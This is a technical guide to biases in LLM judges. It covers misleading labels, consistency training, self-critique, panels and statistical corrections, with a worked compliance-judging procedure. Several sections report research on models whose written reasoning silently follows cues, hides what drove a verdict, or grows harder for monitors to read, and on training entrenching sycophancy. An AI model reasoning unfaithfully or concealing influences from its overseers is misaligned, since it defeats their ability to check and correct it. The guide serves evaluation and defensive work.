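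Suppose a shop accepts returns within 30 days, refunds the original card, and makes the customer pay the return postage. A customer asks how to return some headphones. The draft reply explains the deadline and the refund correctly but leaves out the postage. A judge that sees no label might write:

> The reply gives the correct deadline and explains how the refund will arrive, which covers the question. It could also have mentioned the return postage, but this is a minor gap. Score: 4

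Now suppose the prompt says that an earlier reviewer gave the reply a 2:

> The reply gives the correct deadline. However, it does not warn the customer about the return postage, so they may face a cost they did not expect. This is a serious omission in a reply about returns. Score: 2

Both of these invented rationales describe the reply accurately, and neither mentions the earlier reviewer. The label changed only how serious the missing postage seems. Someone who read only the second rationale would probably find it reasonable, and checking its facts would reveal no errors.

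### Reasoning that leaves out the cue

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave the first clear demonstration that a written rationale can follow the label in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They had models reason through multiple-choice questions with a misleading cue in the prompt, either solved examples whose correct answer was always "(A)" or an answer suggested by the user. The models shifted towards the cued answer and wrote arguments for it without mentioning the cue. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) report in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* that, in some settings, reasoning led a model to a cued answer it would otherwise have avoided.

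Chua and colleagues extended the experiment to nine cues, using GPT-3.5 Turbo. Without a cue, the model chose a particular wrong answer 12.5% of the time. When the user suggested that answer, the model chose it 35.5% of the time, and its accuracy fell from about 62% to 48%.

Another of their cues closely resembles an earlier wrong verdict. The prompt included the question as a solved example with a wrong answer, then an instruction to ignore any incorrect labels, then the same question again. The model repeated the wrong answer 48% of the time, and its accuracy fell to 35%.

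The team then read 1,040 responses in which GPT-3.5 or one of two retrained versions of it had followed a cue. For seven of the nine cues, no response mentioned the cue. GPT-3.5 mentioned the user's suggestion in 4% of cases.

Checking the logic of the reasoning would have caught only some of these errors. In a sample of GPT-3.5's responses to academic questions, 27% argued coherently for the cued wrong answer, and another 24% argued for it with obvious logical faults. In one case, the model first reasoned that oil spills reduce the nutrients available to plants. When cued towards a different option, it argued that oil can increase those nutrients as it breaks down.

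Reasoning models also leave cues out of their rationales. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added hints to benchmark questions and checked whether the models disclosed using them. According to *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), the models disclosed this in less than 20% of samples.

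All these models were answering questions. Applying the results to judges assumes that a label affects a verdict in the same way that a suggestion affects an answer. This is most plausible when the label is an earlier grade or category, because it states a verdict directly. With an author's name, the judge first has to associate the name with good or bad work. A judge also has a whole candidate answer to read, which gives it more evidence against a wrong label but also more material for a rationale that supports the label.

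### Answers that form before the reasoning

A label could mislead a judge by distorting its reasoning, or by settling the verdict before the reasoning starts. Cox and colleagues looked inside five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families for answers formed before the reasoning. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether an action is socially acceptable, whether a sentence about sports is plausible, and whether a conclusion follows from its premises.

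The researchers recorded each model's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers, at the last point before the reasoning began. For each model and task, they averaged the activity over the training questions that the model went on to answer "yes" (μ_yes) and those it answered "no" (μ_no), then took the difference:

w = μ_yes − μ_no

For a new question, the researchers predicted "yes" more strongly when the activity pointed more closely in the direction of w. The table reports the AUC of these predictions, which is the chance that a random "yes" response scores higher than a random "no" response. Guessing gives 0.5. The last two columns show how often correct answers changed when the researchers replaced the written reasoning with dots or misleading reasoning.

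| Task | AUC, range over the models | Average accuracy gain from reasoning, in points | Changed with dots | Changed with misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99 to 1.00 | 1.2 | 2% to 14% | 52% to 78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.99 to 1.00 | −0.2 | 0% to 2% | 10% to 38% |
| Sports | 0.81 to 0.96 | 9.4 | 10% to 52% | 16% to 54% |
| Logic | 0.69 to 0.88 | 9.7 | 0% to 20% | 18% to 40% |

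On the first two tasks, the model's final answer was almost completely predictable before it had written any reasoning, even when that answer was wrong. The smaller Gemma model was right about only 77% of the anachronisms, so a measure that tracked the truth perfectly would have predicted its answers with an AUC of roughly 0.8. The actual AUC was 0.997. Predictions were weakest for logic, where reasoning also improved accuracy most.

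Misleading reasoning overturned more than half of the correct answers about anachronisms, so what a model writes can still change its early answer. This may partly explain why Tapwal and colleagues' judges held steady when they had to quote evidence before scoring.

Cox and colleagues also tried to change the model's answers by adding a multiple of w to its activity while it wrote. This flipped answers more often than equally large changes in random directions did. One model, when pushed towards "yes", wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which made an implausible sentence seem plausible. Another wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall and then rejected the statement that they were the cheapest.

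GPT-5-mini classified the reasoning behind a sample of 200 flipped answers. In 47 cases, false premises supported the new answer. In 40, the premises were true but did not support it, and in 108 they were false and did not support it. Cases of this last kind became more common as the push grew stronger, so in many of the flips the model was probably no longer reasoning properly. The classifications are somewhat unreliable, since GPT-5-mini gave the same classification for only 81.5% of the sample when it classified the cases again.

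The researchers kept applying the push while the model wrote its final answer, so the push may have changed the answer directly. The method also worked poorly on GPT-OSS-20B, the one reasoning model they tested. Its answers were harder to predict on every task except anachronisms, and pushing along w changed them barely more than a random push did. Reasoning models may form more of the answer while they write.

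The prompts in this experiment contained no wrong labels. This explanation applies to a misled judge only if the judge leans towards a verdict by the end of the prompt and a label shifts this lean as the artificial push did. The first assumption seems reasonable for a compliance check, which resembles the question of whether an action is acceptable. It is less certain for a score on a long essay.

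### How much newer models reveal

Written reasoning may become a less complete record as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute has tested frontier models before release, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that help a monitor catch bad behaviour are weakening. For example, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing out any working, up from a previous best of about 6 minutes.

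Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to do so throughout very long texts. As recently as March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* described this ability as low across frontier models. The institute tested it only with explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show that judges conceal labels without being told to.

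*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) links both changes to ordinary model development. Models that predict text better can solve more problems without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase their control over what they write. Training may also make reasoning easier to monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026) report in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that rewarding reasoning for being informative about the model's output had this effect in all three models whose reasoning had become less revealing.

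### Training a model to reason alike with and without a cue

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 to resist cues with a method called bias-augmented consistency training. The model answers a question without a cue, and the researchers save its response. They then add a cue that points to a random answer and train the model to give the saved response to the prompt with the cue. Nobody has to know the correct answer, because the model learns from its own responses.

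The training data contained only one type of cue, a user's suggestion, in many wordings. A control version of the model was trained on its own responses to prompts without cues. The table shows how many percentage points each cue added to the share of responses giving the cued wrong answer, except in the last two rows, which show the percentage of responses that changed.

| Cue | Original model | Control | Consistency training |
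|---|---|---|---|
| User's suggestion | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| Wrongly labelled example | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Wrong answer in the model's own earlier turn | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Swapped order of two candidates | 51 | 48 | 49 |

The result for wrongly labelled examples is encouraging for judges that see earlier verdicts, although the control accounts for 8 points of the 26-point improvement. The improvement was much smaller when the wrong answer appeared to be the model's own, as it would when a judge reviews its previous work.

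The model acted as a judge only in the test that swapped the candidates, where it compared replies from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the training did not help there. Chua and colleagues suggest this was because the model had no cue text to learn to ignore. Position is also hard to train against with this method because two candidates always have some order, while a written label is easier to remove.

After the training, accuracy on ordinary questions fell slightly, from 62.9% to 61.5%. On tasks that required the model to repeat a user's mistakes, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%. A judge trained this way might therefore be worse at following a reference answer when instructed to.

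#### Later versions

Researchers have since tried training models to keep their internal activity, rather than their words, the same with and without the cue. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) compared the two approaches. Matching the words protected better against attempts to bypass safety rules, while matching the internal activity barely increased refusals of harmless requests.

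Training on whole responses can teach a model to stop mentioning cues while still following them. The responses it trains on never mention a cue, because the model wrote them without seeing one. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, found this effect in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B. When a cue still changed an answer after the training, the models mentioned it much less often than before. The training also made GPT-OSS-20B follow a planted earlier answer more often.

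Their alternative rewards only the final answers. The model answers each question many times with and without the cue. Let p be the share of cued responses that give the cued answer, and p₀ the share without the cue. For each cued response, T is 1 if it gives the cued answer and 0 otherwise, and the reward is

r = −(p − p₀)(T − p).

If p is 0.40 and p₀ is 0.05, a response that gives the cued answer gets −0.21 and any other response gets +0.14. The reward is zero when the two shares match and does not depend on whether the reasoning mentions the cue. On cue types absent from training, this method reduced cue-following at least as well as the original, and the models kept mentioning the cues. However, GPT-OSS-20B mentioned the trained cue less often.

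None of these methods seems to teach a model to tell when a cue is right. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained two small models with four of the methods. On questions that a model got wrong without a cue, a cue to the correct answer lost about as much influence as a cue to another wrong answer. Many tests miss this because they use only wrong cues. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026), for example, every suggested answer is wrong.

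The protection was usually strongest when the cue came before the answer options, as it had in training. When the cue came at the end of the prompt, the two methods that match internal processing removed less than a tenth of its effect. These models answered with a single letter, so the experiment gives little evidence about their reasoning. Still, an operator who trains a judge with labels above the candidate should also test it with labels below.

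Consistency training also cannot correct a model that is already biased without the cue, because the training target is the model's own behaviour. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Gupta et al., 2026) reports that this training made models more sycophantic if they already flattered users.

### Checking a rationale

Most operators can't retrain their judge, but they can compare its rationales with and without the label:

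1. Take a sample of judgments made with the label in the prompt.
2. Remove the label and have the judge write a new rationale and verdict in a new conversation. Asking it to revise the old rationale would leave the label's influence in the text.
3. Repeat both versions several times.
4. Compare the verdicts.
5. List the facts and faults that each rationale cites, and note whether it treats each fault as minor or serious.
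6. Record whether each labelled rationale mentions the label, and whether it accepts or rejects it.

The person doing the listing should not know which rationales came from labelled prompts, so someone else should first delete any mention of the label from the rationales. If the judge needs the label as a reference answer, the operator can replace it with a verified answer instead of removing it.

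To measure how much the evidence cited in two rationales overlaps, divide the number of points they share by the total number of distinct points across the two. In the headphones example, the first rationale cites the deadline, the refund and the postage, while the second cites only the deadline and the postage, so the overlap is 2/3. Two rationales written without any label could easily differ by as much, so the check needs repeated runs of both versions. The missing postage also went from minor to serious, which is more informative than the difference in overlap. If the same shift appears across many items, but rarely between unlabelled runs, the label is probably affecting how the judge weighs evidence.

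This can happen even when the verdicts stay the same, and the label may then change the verdict on closer cases. If the verdict changes but the evidence and its weight do not, either the rationale doesn't explain the verdict or the change was due to chance. With an open model, an operator can also replace the rationale with dots, as Cox and colleagues did, and ask for the verdict. An unchanged verdict suggests that the judge didn't need the rationale to reach it, though this is not a fault if the verdict is correct.

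#### What a mention of the label means

You can't reliably tell whether a judge followed a label by checking whether its rationale mentions it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned the claimed majority in order to reject it, and the models in Chua and colleagues' experiment followed most cues without ever mentioning them.

Suppose repeated runs show that a label changed 20 of 200 verdicts. The judge mentioned the label in 2 of those 20 cases and in 38 of the other 180, mostly to dismiss it. An operator who reviewed every rationale that mentions the label would read 40 and find only 2 of the 20 affected verdicts. The label changed 5% of the verdicts whose rationales mention it and 11% of the rest, so in this example the label is less likely to have changed a verdict if the rationale mentions it.

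How often a judge seems to mention labels also depends on what counts as a mention. Imran and colleagues counted any text that would make no sense without the cue, including indirect references. They point out that someone who doesn't know the cue would notice fewer of these. They also warn that in a single pair of responses, chance can mimic a cue's effect or hide it.

Mentions are still worth recording because they can expose a label the operator did not know about. If a rationale refers to "the previous score of 2", the operator should check whether the software is passing old scores to the judge.

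## Choosing and combining other protections

When an operator finds an old score in the judge's prompt, the first thing to try is deleting it. The other protections require more resources and are less effective, so they make sense mainly for cues that have to stay in the prompt or that nobody has found yet.

### Removing the label

Deleting a label requires no extra model calls and removes all of its influence, including any that the judge's rationale wouldn't reveal. Changing the judge's settings doesn't remove that influence. When Kapetanovic and colleagues ran their eight judges at four temperatures from 0 to 2, the prior-score block lowered scores by an average of 0.21 to 0.27 points at each temperature.

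Software that removes known labels will miss any field that another team adds later. It is safer to build the prompt from a short list of permitted fields, such as the message, the campaign description and the rules. Someone should also read a few complete prompts exactly as the model receives them.

The operator can still use the label outside the prompt. Software can compare it with the judge's blind verdict and send disagreements to a person. On the 441 Infobip messages, the plain judge's blind verdicts differed from the classifier's labels about 127 times, and the classifier was wrong in about 75 of those cases. When the prompt included the label, the same judge's verdict differed from it in only about 40 of the 222 cases where the classifier was wrong.

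Removing a misleading cue doesn't work when it is a false statement within the text being judged, such as an invented citation, or when the judge needs the information, such as a reference answer.

### Warnings and self-critique

If a cue has to stay, the operator can warn the judge about it or have the judge check its own verdict for bias. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared these methods in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, using Claude Opus 4.6 and two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B. They tested position bias and six other biases, with 500 items for each. In the other six, the cue always favours the worse answer. That answer is longer, more cheerful, more confident or better formatted, or it cites invented research, or the prompt claims that 90% of people prefer it.

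With the standard prompt, the judge gives its choice without an explanation, so it relies on whatever reasoning the model does by default. The warning adds a description of the bias and an instruction to disregard it. Self-critique takes two more calls. In the first, the model reasons step by step about whether the named bias affected its choice. In the second, it chooses again with that analysis in the prompt.

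Each cell below gives four percentages: standard prompt / warning / self-critique / a separately trained bias detector, described later. The percentages show accuracy, except in the position row, where they show how often the verdict stayed the same when the answers were swapped.

| Bias | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 94.0 / 95.2 / 98.6 / 97.8 | 95.0 / 94.4 / 95.8 / 97.2 | 76.4 / 75.4 / 91.6 / 89.4 |
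| Position | 87.4 / 85.6 / 91.8 / 82.0 | 80.0 / 83.9 / 78.2 / 76.2 | 83.7 / 86.4 / 87.8 / 60.4 |
| Claimed majority | 95.4 / 96.8 / 97.4 / 96.4 | 88.4 / 89.0 / 92.8 / 91.4 | 90.2 / 95.8 / 96.2 / 92.6 |
| Cheerful tone | 86.4 / 90.8 / 89.8 / 87.6 | 86.2 / 86.0 / 89.4 / 88.2 | 78.9 / 81.2 / 82.5 / 82.3 |
| Fabricated citations | 78.8 / 90.6 / 84.4 / 81.2 | 71.2 / 82.8 / 82.4 / 77.6 | 51.0 / 74.8 / 65.6 / 61.8 |
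| Confident wording | 99.0 / 99.0 / 99.4 / 99.0 | 92.4 / 96.0 / 96.2 / 91.4 | 92.8 / 96.4 / 96.2 / 91.6 |
| Formatting | 97.6 / 96.8 / 98.4 / 95.0 | 95.2 / 94.6 / 97.2 / 94.0 | 91.2 / 90.8 / 95.6 / 88.6 |

Self-critique beat the standard prompt in 20 of the 21 cases, and its average gain over all 21 was 4.6 points. The warning helped in 13 cases, made no difference in one and did slight harm in seven, including the formatting cases for all three judges. Its average gain was 3.4 points, most of which came from the fabricated-citation cases. Excluding those cases, the average gain was 1.3 points for the warning and 3.6 for self-critique.

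Some of the gain from self-critique may have little to do with bias. The prompts don't ask the judge to write out any reasoning until the critique, and Gemma's largest gain, 15 points, was on mathematics answers, where reasoning helps regardless of bias. Yin and colleagues didn't test asking the judge to review its answer without mentioning bias, and they don't report accuracy on items without the cues. The results therefore show that self-critique makes judges more accurate when a cue is present, but not how much of the cue's effect it removes.

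#### Fabricated citations

With default reasoning, the judges still made many errors when the wrong answer cited invented research. Claude was right 79% of the time, gpt-oss 71%, and Gemma 51%, which is about the same as guessing. The standard prompt already told them to avoid any bias, so a general reminder was not enough to prevent these errors.

These judges did worse than the 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested, whose median accuracy was 89% when the worse answer contained a fake citation. The items here are probably harder, because the questions come from TruthfulQA, a collection built around popular misconceptions, and the researchers had a model rewrite the correct answers to sound casual or unsure.

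On this cue, a specific warning worked better than self-critique for Claude and about as well as self-critique for gpt-oss. Of the 106 items that Claude got wrong with the standard prompt, the warning fixed 62 and self-critique fixed 28. The warning also made about three correct verdicts wrong, while self-critique made none wrong.

The difference seems to come from the task each method gives the model. The warning tells the judge to discount citations while it is still choosing. The critic has to decide whether a finished choice was biased, and it sees only the judge's answer, not the reasons for it. It is also instructed to treat ambiguous cases as unbiased.

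One question asks what link Andrew Wakefield's paper on autism confirmed. The judge chose the wrong answer, which was that the paper documented a link with vaccination. The critic recognized that the paper was fraudulent, but noted that this answer addressed the question more directly than the correct one, which hesitantly denied any link. It concluded that the judge had chosen the answer for its relevance, and the wrong verdict stood. The critic might have overturned the verdict if it had been asked whether the verdict was correct instead of whether it was biased.

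The correct answer never has a citation in this test, so an operator should check that a judge given such a warning still accepts correct answers with genuine citations.

#### Knowing which bias to expect

Both methods involved naming the bias in advance, which an operator can't do for a cue that nobody has noticed. Yin and colleagues therefore gave Claude two other versions of the critique. In one they asked about "any systematic bias", and in the other they described all seven biases without saying which applied.

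| Critique | Average gain over seven biases, in points | Gain on fabricated citations |
|---|---|---|
| Names the bias | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| Lists all seven | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| Mentions bias in general | 1.8 | 2.0 |

The paper calls a general critique nearly as effective as a specific one, which holds for position and tone. On length, however, the general critique gained less than a point, compared with 4.6 points for the specific one. A list of likely biases is a reasonable compromise between the two. The paper did not test a warning in the same way.

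Telling Claude that another model wrote the verdict it was reviewing changed its final accuracy by at most 0.8 points, so bias towards its own work doesn't seem to weaken its critiques.

### A trained bias detector

Another option is to train a separate model to review the judge's verdicts. In *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (NeurIPS 2025), Yang, Bao and colleagues did this for biases caused by length, position, claimed majorities and tone. They labelled a verdict as biased if the judge had been right before the cue was added and wrong afterwards. A larger model then wrote an analysis of each verdict, and the team used about 1,670 analyses that reached the right conclusion to train detectors with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. When a detector flags a verdict, the judge receives the detector's analysis and decides again.

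The 8-billion-parameter detector raised the accuracy of eight judges by an average of 18.5 points over three of the biases. Much of that gain came from the length test, where the correct answer was just a number and the wrong one included a paragraph of working. Accuracy rose by 37.2 points on that test, but by only 9.9 points against a false majority, which is more similar to a wrong label. A warning helped these older judges much less. Under a false majority, it raised Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy from 65.6% to 66.4%, while the detector raised it to 71.0%.

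With the newer judges in the table above, self-critique beat the detector in 20 of 21 cases. The detector did help with fabricated citations, which were not in its training data. But it made all three judges less consistent when the answers swapped places, even though its training data included position bias. Gemma's consistency fell from 83.7% to 60.4%. The detector adds about 1.5 seconds and a quarter of a cent per item, and the operator has to host it. That may be worthwhile for a small or old judge, but there is little reason to add it to a strong one.

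### Other judges, panels and debates

Switching to another model may help more than any prompt. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how many of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong when the prompt claimed that most people preferred the worse answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o4-mini were about equally accurate without the claim (74.0% and 72.8%), but Claude lost 19.5% of its correct verdicts with it and o4-mini lost 8.8%. An operator who compared the judges only on clean items would have missed this difference. JudgeLM-7B, a small model trained specifically for judging, lost 40.8%.

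Using several models helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and the majority label counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The formula for correlated votes given earlier therefore makes nine votes equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation would not raise this above 2.6.

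The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 67.5% for its average member. On a second set of items, the panel scored 77.7% and its best member 84.2%. A panel therefore gives some protection to an operator who doesn't know which judge is best, but it requires nine times as many calls. An operator with enough human labels to identify the best judge can use that one. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

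Agreement among the nine models was also weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seems. All nine gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them. A wrong label in the prompt would add another source of shared error, and none of these prompts contained one.

Having judges debate doesn't solve the problem of misleading cues. In *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a judge scored two answers, a critic challenged the scores, and the judge reconsidered, for up to three rounds. Both could see the misleading cue. When GPT-4o-mini judged MT-Bench answers alone, it kept 74.6% of its verdicts after the prompt claimed that a majority preferred one answer. It kept 66.7% after one round of debate with a copy of itself and 70.4% after three rounds.

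Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias, but their figures show more clearly that it makes verdicts unstable. They also measured how often verdicts stayed the same after an instruction to reason first, which contains no misleading claim. One round of debate lowered GPT-4o-mini's consistency on this test from 83.5% to 73.1%, a larger drop than with the false majority. Amplified bias and instability are hard to separate without rerunning each debate unchanged. The critic's instructions encouraged it to disagree, which probably contributed.

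A different arrangement did less harm. Several models judged separately, and another model read their judgments before choosing one or writing its own. Consistency was usually within about two points of a single judge's, so the extra calls made little difference.

Debate did help when the cue was answer order and the critic was a model modified so that the order could not affect it. With this critic, GPT-4o-mini's consistency when the answers were swapped rose from 79.3% alone to 83.1% after three rounds, while using a copy of itself as the critic lowered it to 64.8%. The equivalent for a wrong label would be a critic whose prompt omits the label, but an operator who can remove the label for the critic can normally remove it for the judge as well.

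### What combinations cost

Several changes to the judging procedure take little extra compute and can raise accuracy when the prompt contains no wrong label. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared nine methods on five judges. The table shows percentage agreement with the correct or human verdict for a plain prompt, a chain-of-thought prompt and a combined method. The combined method adds a rubric to the reasoning and runs the prompt in both orders, which doubles the number of calls. It declares a tie if the two verdicts differ.

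| Judge | MT-Bench: plain / reasoning / combined | LLMBar: plain / reasoning / combined |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 / 66.2 / 65.5 | 83.5 / 83.5 / 76.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 / 65.2 / 69.5 | 74.0 / 87.0 / 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 / 65.4 / 65.7 | 73.4 / 76.4 / 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 / 66.0 / 69.5 | 66.5 / 70.5 / 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 / 65.5 / 71.0 | 80.0 / 83.0 / 81.0 |

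The combined method beat the other two for four of the five judges on MT-Bench, where human raters sometimes call a tie. It lowered accuracy for three judges on LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky pairs that always have a winner, so every declared tie is an error. Turning disagreements into ties therefore makes sense only where a tie can be the right answer. Gemini Flash with the combined method was the most accurate configuration on MT-Bench and cost about $0.001 per comparison, a fifteenth of the price of Claude with the same method.

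Sampling can be cheap too. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) tested judges with reasoning switched off, which scored four responses to each of 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2. Adding one sentence about what matters for the type of task raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 71.7% to 74.7% at almost no cost. Averaging eight scores per response instead raised it to 81.5% at five times the cost, and doing both raised it to 83.6%. With both methods, GPT-5.4 mini reached 81.5% for about a quarter of what GPT-5.4 cost at the same accuracy. Most of the gain from sampling came with the first three scores.

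Much of that gain probably came from breaking ties, since a tie for first place counted as an error and averaging cut the tie rate from 20.4% to 4.5%. Averaging should therefore help less when a judge chooses between categories. The spread of a judge's scores predicted which verdicts were wrong only slightly better than chance, so sending just the unstable verdicts to a stronger model brought little benefit.

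Neither study put a wrong label in the prompt, so their gains support using the tested methods to improve a blind judge but don't show how a judge misled by such a label would respond.

### Correcting totals with human labels

A judge with known faults can still produce a usable total if the operator measures how often it errs in each direction. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adapts a 1978 epidemiology formula for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

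For a compliance judge that only passes or rejects messages, sensitivity is the share of compliant messages it passes, and specificity is the share of violations it rejects. People label a sample of messages to measure both. The messages the judge passes are a mixture of compliant ones and missed violations:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

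true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose sensitivity is 0.9, specificity is 0.8, and the judge passes 70% of messages. The corrected rate is (0.70 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.7, or 0.714.

Now suppose a software change adds a "compliant" label to every message, and the judge starts missing more violations, lowering its specificity to 0.6. The messages themselves haven't changed, but the judge now passes 75.7% of them. The old correction turns this into 0.796, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected figure. With the new specificity, the formula gives (0.757 + 0.6 − 1) / 0.5, or 0.714 again.

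The human-labelled sample must therefore carry the same classifier labels as the real data when the judge sees it. A sample without them would measure the judge under conditions the operator isn't using. Invented labels are a poor substitute, since the classifier's real mistakes swayed the Infobip judge more than random ones did. If only some messages carry a classifier label, the operator can do what Lee and colleagues suggest for such factors, which is to measure error rates separately for each group, correct each group's total, and combine the results. Each group then needs enough human labels of its own.

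The correction also adds uncertainty. With n judged messages and separate human-labelled samples of m₁ compliant messages and m₀ violations, the variance of the corrected rate θ is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²,

where p is the observed rate, q₁ is sensitivity and q₀ is specificity. In the first example, with 1,000 judged messages and 100 human labels of each kind, the 95% interval runs from about 0.64 to 0.79. Having people label 200 randomly chosen messages and ignoring the judge altogether would give a slightly narrower interval, from 0.65 to 0.78.

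Lee and colleagues found the same for all seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85 for the correction to do better, even in the most favourable case, where the true rate is one half. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark. However, the correction also lets the operator reuse one labelled sample for later batches, even if the proportion of compliant messages changes, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same.

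None of this repairs an individual verdict. The formula can estimate how many violations got through, but it can't identify them.

### A procedure for the compliance judge

An operator with a system like Infobip's could apply these protections in the following order.

1. **Take the classifier's category out of the prompt.** Revision notices and attempt numbers can go too.

2. **Measure the blind judge on messages that people have labelled.** The sample should come from real traffic and include all three categories. At Infobip, when the plain judge's blind verdict agreed with the classifier, both were wrong about 47% of the time. A judge like that can flag messages for review but can't clear them, and the operator should look for a better model or clearer rules before trying anything else.

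3. **Decide whether to ask for reasoning.** The reasoning has to come before the verdict in the output, and the prompt can require quotations from the message, as in the evidence-first protocol. Reasoning is worth keeping only if it helps on the real mixture of messages. At Infobip it corrected more of the classifier's errors but spoiled more of its correct labels. At those rates, it raises overall accuracy only if the classifier is wrong on more than about 35% of messages. The Infobip classifier was wrong on half, so reasoning helped slightly. With a much better classifier, the same prompt would make the judge less accurate.

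4. **Deal with cues that can't come out.** A message might claim that the compliance team has already approved it. The operator can add a warning that names this kind of claim, then run the paired test with true and false claims. The warning at Infobip reduced the harm from wrong categories without eliminating it, so the test matters. If the warning leaves too many errors, self-critique is the next thing to try, at about three times the number of calls.

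5. **Add voting only after these steps.** It suits messages near a boundary, so the operator can take three votes and draw more only if they differ. If a misleading claim remains in the message, the paired test should first confirm that the correct category still gets the most votes.

For prohibited content, sending a message to human review when any vote flags it may work better than accepting the most common verdict. In the earlier example, a label cut the share of "shaft" verdicts on a prohibited message from 40% to 35%, enough for "compliant" to win a large vote. If at least one "shaft" verdict among five sends the message to review, the chance of catching it falls only from 92% to 88%. However, a harmless message that draws "shaft" 5% of the time would also go to review 23% of the time.

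6. **Compare the result with the classifier's category in software.** Disagreements go to a person, along with a random sample of agreements, since the judge and the classifier can share a mistake.

7. **Correct the monthly totals.** The human-labelled sample has to go through the whole procedure, including any votes, because voting changes sensitivity and specificity. Reviewed disagreements alone won't do for this, as they over-represent difficult messages. The operator needs a fresh sample whenever the judge model, the prompt or the classifier changes.
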